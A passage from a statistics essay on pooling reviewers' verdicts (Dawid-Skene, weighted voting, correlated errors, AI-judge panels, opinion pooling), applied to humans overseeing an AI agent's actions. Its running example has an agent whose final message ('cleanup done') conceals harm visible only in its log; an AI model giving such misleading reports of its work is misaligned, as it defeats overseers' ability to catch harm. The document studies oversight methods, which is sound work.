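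A biased reviewer can be inaccurate but very useful. Suppose a reviewer rejects every harmful action and also half of the acceptable ones. If a tenth of the actions are harmful, she is right only 55% of the time, but any action she approves is acceptable. Scoring reviewers by accuracy would exclude her, whereas the confusion matrix lets the model weigh her approvals and rejections differently. Passonneau and Carpenter found a similar case among people who labelled the meanings of words. When one worker chose the first dictionary sense of "help", the right answer was often the sixth, so even that worker's wrong answers helped identify the right one.

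Pullin and colleagues give another example, in which five dentists checked X-rays of several thousand teeth for decay. In the fitted model, the first four were very accurate on healthy teeth but missed a good deal of decay, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth. The raw counts help explain this, since all five called 1,880 teeth healthy and only the fifth saw decay on another 789. If the dentists' errors are independent, four of them will rarely all miss the same cavity, so false alarms by the fifth are the more likely explanation for those 789 teeth. This inference would fail if some decay is hard for most dentists to see on an X-ray.

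A reviewer who is always wrong, perhaps from reading the scale upside down, is as informative as one who is always right, provided the team knows which is which. The model can detect one such reviewer by comparison with the others, but not if most of the group is like that. With two labels, swapping every inferred label and changing every reviewer's accuracy from p to 1 − p gives a solution that fits the verdicts exactly as well. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that reviewers are right more than half the time on average. Starting EM from the vote shares usually has the same effect. The model therefore relaxes Condorcet's requirement by allowing individual reviewers to be worse than a coin flip, but it still needs the group to be better than one on average.

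### Weighted majority voting

A simple voting rule follows from the model if there are two equally common labels and each reviewer j is right with the same probability p_j whichever label is true. When such a reviewer votes "harmful", the odds of harm are multiplied by p_j/(1 − p_j), and when the reviewer votes "acceptable", they are divided by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

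log-odds of "harmful" = (sum of w_j over those who voted "harmful") − (sum of w_j over those who voted "acceptable"),

where w_j = log(p_j / (1 − p_j)).

The more probable label is therefore the one whose supporters have the greater total weight. A reviewer who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who does worse has a negative weight. If all reviewers have the same accuracy, above one half, the rule reduces to majority voting. A reviewer's weight does not depend on who else is voting.

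Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, consider five independent experts with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their weights are about 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The best expert outweighs the other four together, so the best possible rule is to follow that expert, who is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 82% of the time.

The weights need not be precise. In the same example, Abramowitz and colleagues have a judge who is right only 60% of the time estimate each expert's accuracy from how often the two would agree. The judge's weights (0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32) are far too small, but they are in the right order and roughly in proportion. The resulting vote is right 89.8% of the time.

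Real reviewers seldom make both kinds of error equally often, so one weight per reviewer may not be enough. In the approval experiment, a rejection from someone who saw only the short description was 5.4 times as likely for a forbidden request as for a harmless one, and an approval was 0.60 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.69 and −0.51, so a rejection from such a reviewer should count more than three times as much as an approval. Passonneau and Carpenter object to weighted voting for this sort of reason. Raykar and colleagues show that with only two labels, the log-odds are still a weighted sum of the votes plus a constant, so the team can keep one weight per reviewer and move the threshold. With more labels, the team needs the full confusion matrices.

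### Evidence from crowdsourcing

Most of the evidence comes from *crowdsourcing*, which means paying many people online a small fee for each item they label. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) compared labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with existing expert labels. They found high agreement on all five language tasks they tested, which included judging the similarity of two words and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also used the Dawid-Skene model to correct for workers' errors, but according to Passonneau and Carpenter, they estimated those errors from *gold items*, whose correct labels were already known. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for correcting for individual error rates than for estimating those rates without known correct labels.

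Raykar and colleagues later tried the second approach on the data about whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset has 800 pairs of sentences, with ten verdicts on each pair from a pool of 164 workers. EM recovered the expert labels more accurately than majority voting and needed fewer workers to reach a given accuracy.

In a much larger exercise, Passonneau and Carpenter took 45 common English words, with about a thousand sentences for each, and had up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence decide which dictionary sense the word had. The 228 workers were untrained but needed a long record of approved work. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 in an earlier project that had trained college students and collected a single label for most sentences. The students' chance-corrected agreement was below 0.5 on 20 of the words. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model fitted to the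 crowdworkers' labels assigned at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99.

The cost figures are persuasive, but the probabilities are less so, because the study had no answer key to check them against. Twenty-five verdicts easily produce near-certainty if their errors are independent. For example, if two labels are equally common and every worker is right 70% of the time, a 16 to 9 split gives the winning label a probability of 0.997. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that a difficult sentence makes workers' errors correlated, which increases the true uncertainty.

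The word "date" shows how the model's confidence can mislead. The model gave its label a probability of at least 99% for 97% of the sentences. But in 17% of cases, the trained annotator chose one sense and the largest group of crowdworkers chose another, and the next edition of the dictionary dropped the sense that the trained annotators had preferred. Much of the disagreement was probably about where one sense ended and the other began. High confidence about which sense the crowd favoured didn't make the distinction between the senses a good one.

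### Adding item difficulty or a classifier

The basic model assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate on all items with the same true label. In practice some are much harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give each labeller i a skill α_i and each item j an ease β_j, which is always positive, and set the probability of a correct label to

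1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j)).

β_j is close to zero for a very hard item, so everyone is close to guessing, whereas anyone with positive skill is nearly always right on a very easy one.

In one of their simulations, everyone labelled the easy images correctly, while on the hard ones good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of the images, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4%, and the model with difficulty 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then have made almost no errors. The published error rates fit a ratio of 1 to 25.)

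The log-odds weights help explain the gap. Half the images were easy, so across all images the bad labellers were right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%. Those accuracies would give a good labeller about three times the weight of a bad one, but on the hard images, where the weights matter, the right ratio is about 18 to 1.

Whitehill and colleagues also tested their model on 160 photographs of smiles, which crowdworkers had labelled as spontaneous or social. The model matched the labels of certified experts on 125 photographs, and majority voting matched them on 115. Both results are modest, since labelling every smile social would have matched 102. In the model, a skilled labeller's accuracy on a hard item can fall towards 50% but never below it, so an agent's final message that misleads nearly every user doesn't fit the model's definition of a hard item.

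Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also let items differ in how well they separate good raters from bad ones and in how easy they are to guess. They do this because the plain Dawid-Skene model fails to reproduce the pattern of ratings in real data.

Raykar and colleagues replaced the model's single prevalence with a classifier that predicts each item's label from its measurable features, such as the shape of a suspicious region in a scan. Each round of EM retrains the classifier on the current label probabilities and uses its predictions as the starting odds for each item. For an AI agent, the features might include which commands it ran.

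They scored the results by the probability that a random cancerous case ranks above a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their first test used mammography data and five simulated radiologists, two of them good and three only slightly better than chance. The combined labels scored 0.991, against 0.962 for majority voting, and a classifier trained along with them scored 0.913, against 0.882. With one good radiologist and seven poor ones, the combined labels scored 0.967, against 0.872 for majority voting. These conditions favoured the model, because the simulated radiologists made errors exactly as it assumes.

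### When majority voting does as well

In Raykar and colleagues' test with real radiologists, the combined labels showed less of an advantage over majority voting. Four radiologists had assessed 75 breast lesions on MRI scans, and biopsies had shown that 28 were malignant and 47 benign. The combined labels scored 0.944 and majority voting 0.937, a difference of about nine of the 1,316 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion. The classifier gained more, scoring 0.879 against 0.828 for one trained on majority labels. On the radiologists' original five-point scale, the labels did improve somewhat. EM placed 24 of the 28 malignant lesions in the two most suspicious categories, while majority voting placed 20 there.

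Small gains like these are to be expected when the reviewers are all reasonably good. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a result that if every reviewer is better than chance, simple majority voting can come close to the best possible weighted vote. In Passonneau and Carpenter's study, the crowd's most popular answer, the model's label and the trained annotator's label mostly matched for about half of the words. A team whose reviewers are similar in skill gains little from estimating their error rates, and it risks estimating them badly.

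Gao and Zhou prove results for two extreme cases. In the first, a few reviewers are always right and the rest guess at random. Majority voting then works in a large crowd only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the number of reviewers. Among 100 reviewers, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time with 10 experts and about 38% of the time with three. The Dawid-Skene model can identify the experts by their agreement with one another, and its error falls exponentially as the number of experts grows, provided there are enough items to compare.

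Majority voting beats the Dawid-Skene model in Gao and Zhou's second case. There are two types of item and two equally large groups of reviewers. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own type and guesses on the other. One type is rare, say 100 items out of 10,000. Because nearly all the items are common, the model estimates that the group that knows the common type is about 80% accurate and the other group about 50%. It gives the second group almost no weight, so on the rare items it relies on reviewers who are guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that, with enough data, the model has at least a 30% chance of getting an eighth or more of the rare items wrong. Majority voting does much better because half of the voters on every item are informed and the others' guesses tend to cancel out.

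Suppose a company's reviewers mostly judge an agent's emails and only occasionally its changes to a database. The engineers may have no particular skill at judging emails, so the model would rate them as poor reviewers overall and give their verdicts almost no weight when the agent deletes a table. The company could avoid this by fitting the model separately to each kind of task, if it has enough verdicts on database changes. Gao and Zhou's theorem covers the harder case where nobody has recorded each item's type or which reviewers know about that type.

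## What goes wrong with Dawid-Skene when reviewers saw different things?

Reviewers who read the same final message miss the same hidden harms, so their errors are not conditionally independent. The Dawid-Skene model has no term for reviewers seeing the same information, so it treats their agreement as evidence of skill.

### An example with 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Eighty are harmless, ten do harm visible in the final message, and ten do harm visible only in the log. Four reviewers read only the message, and a fifth reads the log, which includes the message. Each reviewer correctly reports what they see.

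| Actions | Number | Four message readers | Log reader | Label from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Visibly harmful | 10 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Harmful only in the log | 10 | acceptable | harmful | acceptable |

Majority voting misses the ten hidden harms by four votes to one. Weighting the votes by the reviewers' true error rates would correct this, since the log reader is never wrong and the message readers miss half of all harmful actions. But Dawid-Skene has to estimate those rates from the votes, and its best fit wrongly puts the prevalence of harm at 10%, treats the message readers as perfect, and gives the log reader a false-alarm rate of 10/90, or about 11%.

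The model chooses the prevalence and error rates that make the observed votes most probable. With the hidden harms labelled acceptable, the probabilities of the three patterns are

everyone approves: 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8

everyone rejects: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

only the log reader rejects: 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1.

These match the observed shares exactly, so no other labelling can fit better.

The correct labelling fits the votes much worse. Under it, prevalence is 0.2 and each message reader has a sensitivity of 0.5. If their errors were independent, the probability that all four would catch a harmful action would be 0.5⁴, as would the probability that all four would miss it. Each of these two vote patterns therefore gets a probability of 0.2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0125, although each makes up 0.1 of the data. The message readers would split on an average of 17.5 of the 100 actions, but they never do. The difference in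 log-likelihood is 20 × ln(0.1/0.0125), or about 42, so the observed votes are about 10¹⁸ times as probable under the wrong labelling.

Starting EM from the vote shares, as is usual, doesn't help either. Each hidden harm starts with a 0.2 probability of being harmful, which falls to about 0.001 after one round.

With m message readers, the gap is 20 × (m − 1) × ln 2. It is zero for one message reader and grows by about 14 with each additional one, even though the additional readers see the same message and add no information. A company that used the fitted error rates to decide which reviewers to keep would dismiss the only one who found the hidden harms.

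### Why more votes do not help

There are really three kinds of action: harmless, visibly harmful, and harmful only in the log. A model with these three classes reproduces the observed shares exactly, but so does the wrong two-class model. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters would therefore choose the two-class model, which has 11 parameters instead of 17.

Even a team that chose three classes would not know what the third one meant. The votes would be the same if the ten disputed actions were harmless and the log reader raised a false alarm whenever a command contained the word "delete". Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiable*, meaning that different explanations predict the same data. More votes in the same proportions would not show which explanation is right.

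Adding people who read the log can change which labelling fits better. With two log readers and four message readers, the labelling with the hidden harms as acceptable still fits better than the correct one, by about 10 points of log-likelihood. With three log readers, the correct labelling fits better by about 21 points. Under the two-class model, either the message readers' agreement or the log readers' agreement has to be a coincidence, and the better-fitting labelling requires the less improbable one. The label on a hidden harm therefore depends on how many people the team assigned to each document, which is not a good reason for it to change.

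### Correlated errors in medicine and among AI judges

In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Skene and colleagues applied the method to ten anaesthetists' judgments of 200 patients, made with limited information. Such a study can show that one anaesthetist is stricter than another. But if the information left out a patient's heart condition, all ten could miss it, and their fitted error rates would not reflect the mistake.

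*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) measured the resulting bias in simulations of four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The simulated data were fitted with a two-class model that assumed independence, as Dawid-Skene does. Across 504 combinations of settings, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in one case in forty. It also tended to underestimate the prevalence of disease and the specificity of the other two tests. The model makes the same three errors in the 100-action example, where it puts the message readers' sensitivity at 100% instead of 50%, the prevalence of harm at 10% instead of 20%, and the log reader's specificity at 89% instead of 100%.

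Recent evidence on label aggregation comes mostly from panels of AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli summarises the overlap in the judges' errors with the *effective number* of judges,

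n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. An average over n correlated judges is about as noisy as one over n_eff independent judges. The four message readers make identical errors, so ρ is 1 and they count as one. For Kohli's nine judges, ρ was 0.39 and the effective number 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

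The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The Dawid-Skene model did slightly worse than the majority, at 70.7%. On a second dataset it did slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%, and on two others it made almost no difference. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the majority's accuracy on the first dataset only to 72.2%, so poor estimates of individual accuracy were not the main problem. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may reflect debatable reference answers, since the human annotators had disagreed on many of the items.

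*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that better judges may share more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies chose the better of two answers 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Among ten judges built from weaker open models, the correlation was about 0.2.

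All the judges on these panels read the same items, so differences in what they saw can't explain their shared errors. Similar training is a more likely cause. People also miss the same things on hard items. In a project that Passonneau and Carpenter mention, annotators who marked names in text tended to miss the same ones. Human reviewers with partial views have this problem in addition to the missing documents.

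### Recording who saw what

A team can record which documents the reviewer had for each verdict, and estimate a separate confusion matrix for each reviewer and view. The probabilities θ_j(k, v) become θ_j,s(k, v), where s is the view, meaning the set of documents the reviewer had. If Ana sometimes reads messages and sometimes logs, her poor record on messages no longer lowers the weight of her verdicts on logs. Reviewers need to rotate between views, because otherwise the team can't separate a reviewer's habits from the limits of the documents.

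Separate matrices alone would change nothing in the 100-action example, because each reviewer has only one view. The team would also need to stop counting the four message readers as four independent sources. If it merges their verdicts into one, the correct labelling gives each harmful pattern a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals its observed share. The log-likelihood gap of 42 disappears, but the wrong labelling still fits as well as it did before. Two sources with two possible verdicts each produce only three independent frequencies, and the model has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each source.

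Recording what each reviewer saw therefore removes the evidence against the correct verdict but adds none for it. The team still needs an outside reason to trust the log reader. The log might include everything in the message, so she knew all that the others knew when she disagreed with them. Or she might have raised few false alarms on earlier cases.

An experiment by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim shows why it helps to know which reviewers share a weakness. They altered the reference labels in a set of 2,000 pairs of answers so that judges who were easily swayed by the order of the answers tended to be wrong together. As the share of altered labels rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of labels with at least a three-quarters majority fell from 90% to 79%. The average correlation between votes also fell, from 0.22 in the unaltered data to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. At the 20%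 level, a general discount for correlated judges lowered accuracy by another 3.3 points, while ranking the labels by their support from judges outside the vulnerable group raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

The experiment created the problem that this second method was designed to solve. On eight factual-accuracy datasets with unaltered labels, neither method beat a simple majority vote. With human reviewers, we could at least use a record of who saw what to identify one group that is likely to share errors.

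### Letting reviewers answer "cannot tell"

An approval from a message reader may mean that the message showed the action to be safe, or only that it mentioned nothing wrong. A "cannot tell from what I saw" option separates these cases. In the example, careful message readers would reject the ten visibly harmful actions and choose this option for the other 90, because any of those might be harmful in a way that only the log shows.

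If the team treats "cannot tell" as no vote, the log reader is the only voter on 90 actions. Dawid-Skene allows this because it does not need a verdict from every reviewer on every action. The share of "harmful" votes is 100% on all 20 harmful actions and zero on the harmless ones, so majority voting labels all 100 actions correctly. EM starts from these labels and does not change them.

If the team instead treats "cannot tell" as a third verdict with its own column in the confusion matrix, the four message readers agree on "cannot tell" for exactly the 90 actions they previously agreed were acceptable. Only the name of the verdict has changed, so the model fits the data exactly as before. It puts the ten hidden harms in the same class as the harmless actions and again attributes false alarms to the log reader.

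Leaving out "cannot tell" answers loses a little information. Message readers give that answer for every harmless action but for only half of the harmful ones, so it is weak evidence that an action is harmless. Counting that evidence once would be reasonable, but the third column counts it four times. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) also skips missing verdicts when combining the votes of AI judges, although those verdicts were missing because the software couldn't read the judges' answers.

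This remedy depends on reviewers knowing what they have not seen. The user who read "cleanup done" probably thought he knew enough to approve. A team could help by listing the documents each view omits, and it should not penalise people for abstaining. The abstentions also show that 90 of the 100 labels depend on only one person's judgment. A careless log reader would now do more damage than before, so some of those actions should go to a second log reader.

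### Modelling the dependence

Merging the message readers' verdicts works in the example because they never disagree. Real reviewers also make individual mistakes. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) allows for both shared information and individual mistakes by adding a layer between the true label and the verdicts. Each group of reviewers has a hidden variable, which here could stand for what an attentive reader of the message would conclude, and each reviewer's verdict is an imperfect copy of it. Reviewers in the same group make independent errors once their group's variable is fixed, and the hidden variables of different groups are independent once the true label is fixed.

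The 100-action example has only two groups, so we can't use this model to choose between the labellings either. A third group would provide seven independent frequencies, the minimum needed to estimate the seven unknowns. It might consist of people who inspect the database itself, provided they don't tend to miss the same harms as the readers of the message or the log. If a group has only one member, we also can't tell from the votes which errors are her own mistakes and which come from the limits of her document.

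Jaffe and colleagues can also look for groups when nobody has recorded them. If all reviewers' errors are independent given the true label, the covariance between the verdicts of reviewers i and j is a product v_i × v_j, with one number for each reviewer. For any four reviewers, it follows that

cov(i, j) × cov(k, l) = cov(i, l) × cov(k, j).

Reviewers who share a hidden source can break this equality, so the method searches for pairs that often do so.

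Comparing covariances detects nothing in the 100-action example. The covariance is 0.09 between two message readers and 0.08 between a message reader and the log reader, so any four reviewers that include the log reader give 0.09 × 0.08 on both sides of the comparison. The votes therefore look exactly like those of independent reviewers. A second log reader would reveal the two groups, because the covariance between the two log readers is 0.16, and 0.09 × 0.16 is more than twice 0.08 × 0.08. Even then, the comparison would not show which group to believe.

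With many sources, the approach can help. Jaffe and colleagues tested it on the outputs of about a hundred programs that look for mutations in tumour DNA. Compared with a method that assumed independence, it lowered the average of the false-alarm and miss rates from 1.7% to 1.6% on one dataset, from 2.8% to 2.3% on another, and from 2.3% to 1.8% on a third. A rule that assumed independence but used each program's true accuracy did no better than that method, so knowing the individual error rates did not make up for ignoring the groups.

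Other models describe the dependence between reviewers directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for every pair of judges, which makes joint "yes" votes more or less likely than they would be if the judges voted independently. The terms can depend on the true label, so a pattern of agreement can itself be evidence about that label. The paper proves that even when every judge is better than chance, the error rate of a rule that assumes independence can stay above a fixed level however many judges are added, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero. This happens when the judges sometimes all lean towards the wrong answer together.

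On real data with six AI judges, their most flexible model was more accurate than weighted majority voting on all three tasks: 90% against 82% for judging relevance, 79% against 72% for toxicity, and 68% against 61% for checking summaries. They fitted the models without the correct labels. These gains are larger than any Kohli found, but the panels and tasks were different, and Kohli didn't test this model.

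A more flexible model can have too many unknowns for the data to determine a unique estimate. Four reviewers produce 15 independent frequencies, and the two-class Dawid-Skene model has nine unknowns. Adding a term for each pair of reviewers under each true label brings the number of unknowns to 21, because there are 12 such terms. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same problem with veterinary tests.

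It is also hard to tell from the votes which terms to include. In simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, a common check that compares observed and predicted correlations flagged the correlated pair of tests only 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 65% of the time. This is probably because the fitted model explained the correlated pair's agreement by treating both tests as accurate, which left some of the independent pair's agreement unexplained. A team that ran such a check on its reviewers might similarly discount the wrong people.

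*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates an item's true quality from other influences that judges share, such as a liking for long answers. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. It normally assumes that the strongest shared influence is quality. In the 100-action example, the strongest shared influence is what the message shows, so this assumption would favour the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the assumption may fail.

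### Gold items that include hidden harms

Medical statisticians reached a similar conclusion about tests for disease. According to a US National Institutes of Health summary of work by Albert and Dodd, it is "nearly impossible" to distinguish between competing models of dependence, even though the choice of model affects the estimated error rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, notes that this is typically so with ten or fewer tests, and most teams have fewer than ten reviewers for one action. Albert and Dodd then studied partial checking in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). The same summary reports that definitive results for even a small percentage of cases make the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

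The reviewers' measured sensitivity depends on which cases the team checks. If a team builds its gold set from harmful actions that everyone recognises, because those labels are easy to agree on, the message readers will catch all of them. The team will then put the message readers' sensitivity at 100%, the same wrong estimate the model gives. If the harm is visible only in the log for half of the harmful gold items, as in the example, the message readers' measured sensitivity will be about 50%.

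Even correct error rates are not enough if the team still counts the four message readers separately. Suppose the gold items show that the log reader rejects 2% of acceptable actions and that everyone else's rates are as in the example. When only the log reader rejects an action, the Dawid-Skene formula compares

harmful: 0.2 × 0.5⁴ × 1 = 0.0125

acceptable: 0.8 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.016,

which gives a 44% probability of harm. If the team counts the message once, the first line becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 and the probability rises to 86%. The team therefore needs both the gold items and the record of who saw what.

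The most useful actions to check are often the disputed ones. In the example, an investigator with the full record could examine a few of the ten actions that only the log reader rejected. All ten would be harmful if she was right, and harmless if she had been reacting to the word "delete", so a few checks would settle a question that more votes could not. In real disputes, the lone dissenter will be right only some of the time, and the team would need more checks to estimate how often. It should not use disputed cases alone to estimate everyone's error rates, because they are not typical of the rest.

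A random sample may contain too few hidden harms. The methods that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested for adapting to shared errors need about 100 trusted labels. If one action in a thousand does hidden harm, 100 random actions have a 90% chance of including none. Developers can instead stage runs where they know the agent did something harmful and the message omits it. Staged runs can also cover harms that appear in neither the message nor the log, such as a file sent through a service that keeps no records. All five reviewers would approve such an action, so no dispute would prompt a check.

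## How should verdicts be pooled when it is known who saw what?

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two people each see it land heads once. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does half the time, so each person reports a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they watched the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, which is four times as likely with the two-headed coin, so the combined probability is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

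When two reviewers reject an agent's action, they may have found separate evidence of harm or read the same line of the log. A team that has recorded who saw what can tell which happened.

### Multiplying the odds

If the evidence is independent, the team can start from the odds of harm before anyone reviews the action and multiply them by each reviewer's *likelihood ratio*. This is how many times as likely the reviewer's verdict is for a harmful action as for an acceptable one:

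odds of harm = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

This is the Dawid-Skene formula for two labels, but a team that knows what each reviewer saw can use one ratio for each separate source of evidence instead of one for each reviewer.

In the case of the deleted table, suppose 20% of the agent's actions are harmful, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 4. Suppose also that people who read the log reject 80% of harmful actions and 10% of acceptable ones. The engineer's rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If someone else inspects the database itself and also rejects the action, and this evidence is independent and equally strong, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

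A second person reading the same log adds much less, because the only new information is whether the engineer misread it. If each reader misreads one log in fifty, two rejections put the probability of harm at 71%, and a hundred rejections would give the same figure. The approval from the user who saw only "cleanup done" has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

Reviewers who see different things may still not have independent evidence. Neyman (2024), *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see one flip land heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. If they saw different flips, multiplying their odds would give 4/5, but the right answer is 3/4. Multiplying fails because both flips depend on the coin's bias, so they are still correlated given the result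 of the next flip. Reviewers with different documents would have the same problem if both documents partly reflected something other than harm, such as how risky the agent's task was.

Reviewers may also report probabilities instead of verdicts. Each report then already includes the prior, so the team has to divide it out once:

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / prior odds.

Suppose that harm has a prior probability of 20% and two reviewers with independent evidence each report 30%. Both have found some evidence of harm, and the combined probability is 42%. Without the correction it would be 16%, which is lower than before anyone looked. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that this correction gives the exact answer for independent evidence with any shared prior. (They describe the uncorrected answer as too high when the prior is 30%, but by their own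 formula it is too low.)

The team can divide out the effect of a document that both reviewers read in the same way. Suppose the prior is 50%, and two reviewers read a log that multiplies the odds of harm by four. Each also reads a separate document that divides the odds by three. Each reviewer reports odds of 4 to 3, or 57%. The combined odds are 4/3 × 4/3 ÷ 4, or 4 to 9, which is 31%. Each reviewer thinks the action was probably harmful because they saw only one of the two reassuring documents, but the combined evidence suggests that it probably wasn't. To make this correction, the team has to know how much the log changes the odds by itself, which it might learn by asking someone to judge from the log alone.

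### Why averages are too moderate

Teams often don't know exactly how much their reviewers' evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's *partial information model* covers the range between complete overlap and none. In this model, an event depends on a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against, and it happens if those in favour outweigh those against. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces, adds them up, and reports the probability they imply. In the simplest version, each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their pieces in common.

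To combine n reports, the model converts each probability p into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. It then multiplies the average z-score by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ),

and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose two people each see 30% of the pool and each report 70%. If they saw the same pieces, the combined answer is 70%. If half of their pieces overlap, it is 77%, and if none do, it is 92%. (Multiplying the odds would give 84% in the last case. The model goes further because the two people have between them seen 60% of everything that decides the outcome.)

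An average would give 70% every time, because an average always falls within the range of the reports. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an average that gives fixed positive weights to at least two different forecasts is under-confident, even if each forecaster is well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

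The usual remedy is *extremizing*, or averaging the forecasts and then moving the result closer to 0 or 1. Neyman calls a version of this a state-of-the-art method and cites a finding that doubling the average log-odds worked well on real forecasts. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor to suit reviewers of AI agents, because the right amount depends on how much the reviewers' information overlaps. In the partial information model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt unless everyone has the same information.

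Satopää and colleagues tested their model on 44 "super-forecasters", chosen for their success in the first year of a forecasting tournament. They had given forecasts for 123 world events, of which 23 happened. The mean squared error was 0.123 for the model, 0.132 for the plain average and 0.152 for always forecasting the overall frequency of 19%. The model estimated the overlap from the forecasts alone. But its improvement over the plain average is small, and it assumes a prior of 50%, so it pushes any average below 50% towards zero. That may have helped because about four in five of the events didn't happen.

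A more general version of the model also beat averaging on two real datasets (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015, *Partial Information Framework*). In one, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. Everyone had the same photographs, so any difference in information came from what each student noticed or used. Reviewers with a long log may also notice or use different parts of it, so a record of which files they opened can overstate how much evidence they share.

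Extremizing is most useful when the reviewers worked from separate evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar note that the average forecast of a team of super-forecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and work together.

Extremizing should also move the average away from the prior rather than away from 50%. If the prior is 20%, two reports of 30% are evidence of harm, so extremizing should raise their average, but moving it away from 50% would lower it. Even extremizing from the prior can move the average in the wrong direction. In the example with one shared log and two reassuring documents, it would raise the reviewers' 57% when the right answer is 31%. Tammet and colleagues simulated reviewers who all had one shared observation and each had one of their own, and found that no single multiplier could correct the error in every case.

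### Linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling

Philosophers and statisticians call this problem *opinion pooling*. The three main rules are:

- *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities.
- *Geometric pooling* averages the log-odds when there are two possible labels.
- *Multiplicative pooling* multiplies the odds, corrected for the prior.

If the prior is 50% and two reviewers report 30% and 80%, linear pooling gives 55%, geometric pooling gives 57% and multiplicative pooling gives 63%. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right choice depends on what the group wants and what information its members have.

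They defend linear pooling as a fair procedure, but not as a way to find the truth. When there are more than two possible states of the world, it is the only rule under which the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts its members' opinions whenever those opinions are identical.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists among the standard objections to linear pooling that the result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose two reviewers put the probability of harm at 20% and 80%, and then a new document multiplies the odds of harm by four. If the team averages first and then updates, it gets 80%. If both reviewers update first, they report 50% and 94%, which average 72%. Geometric pooling gives 80% in either order.

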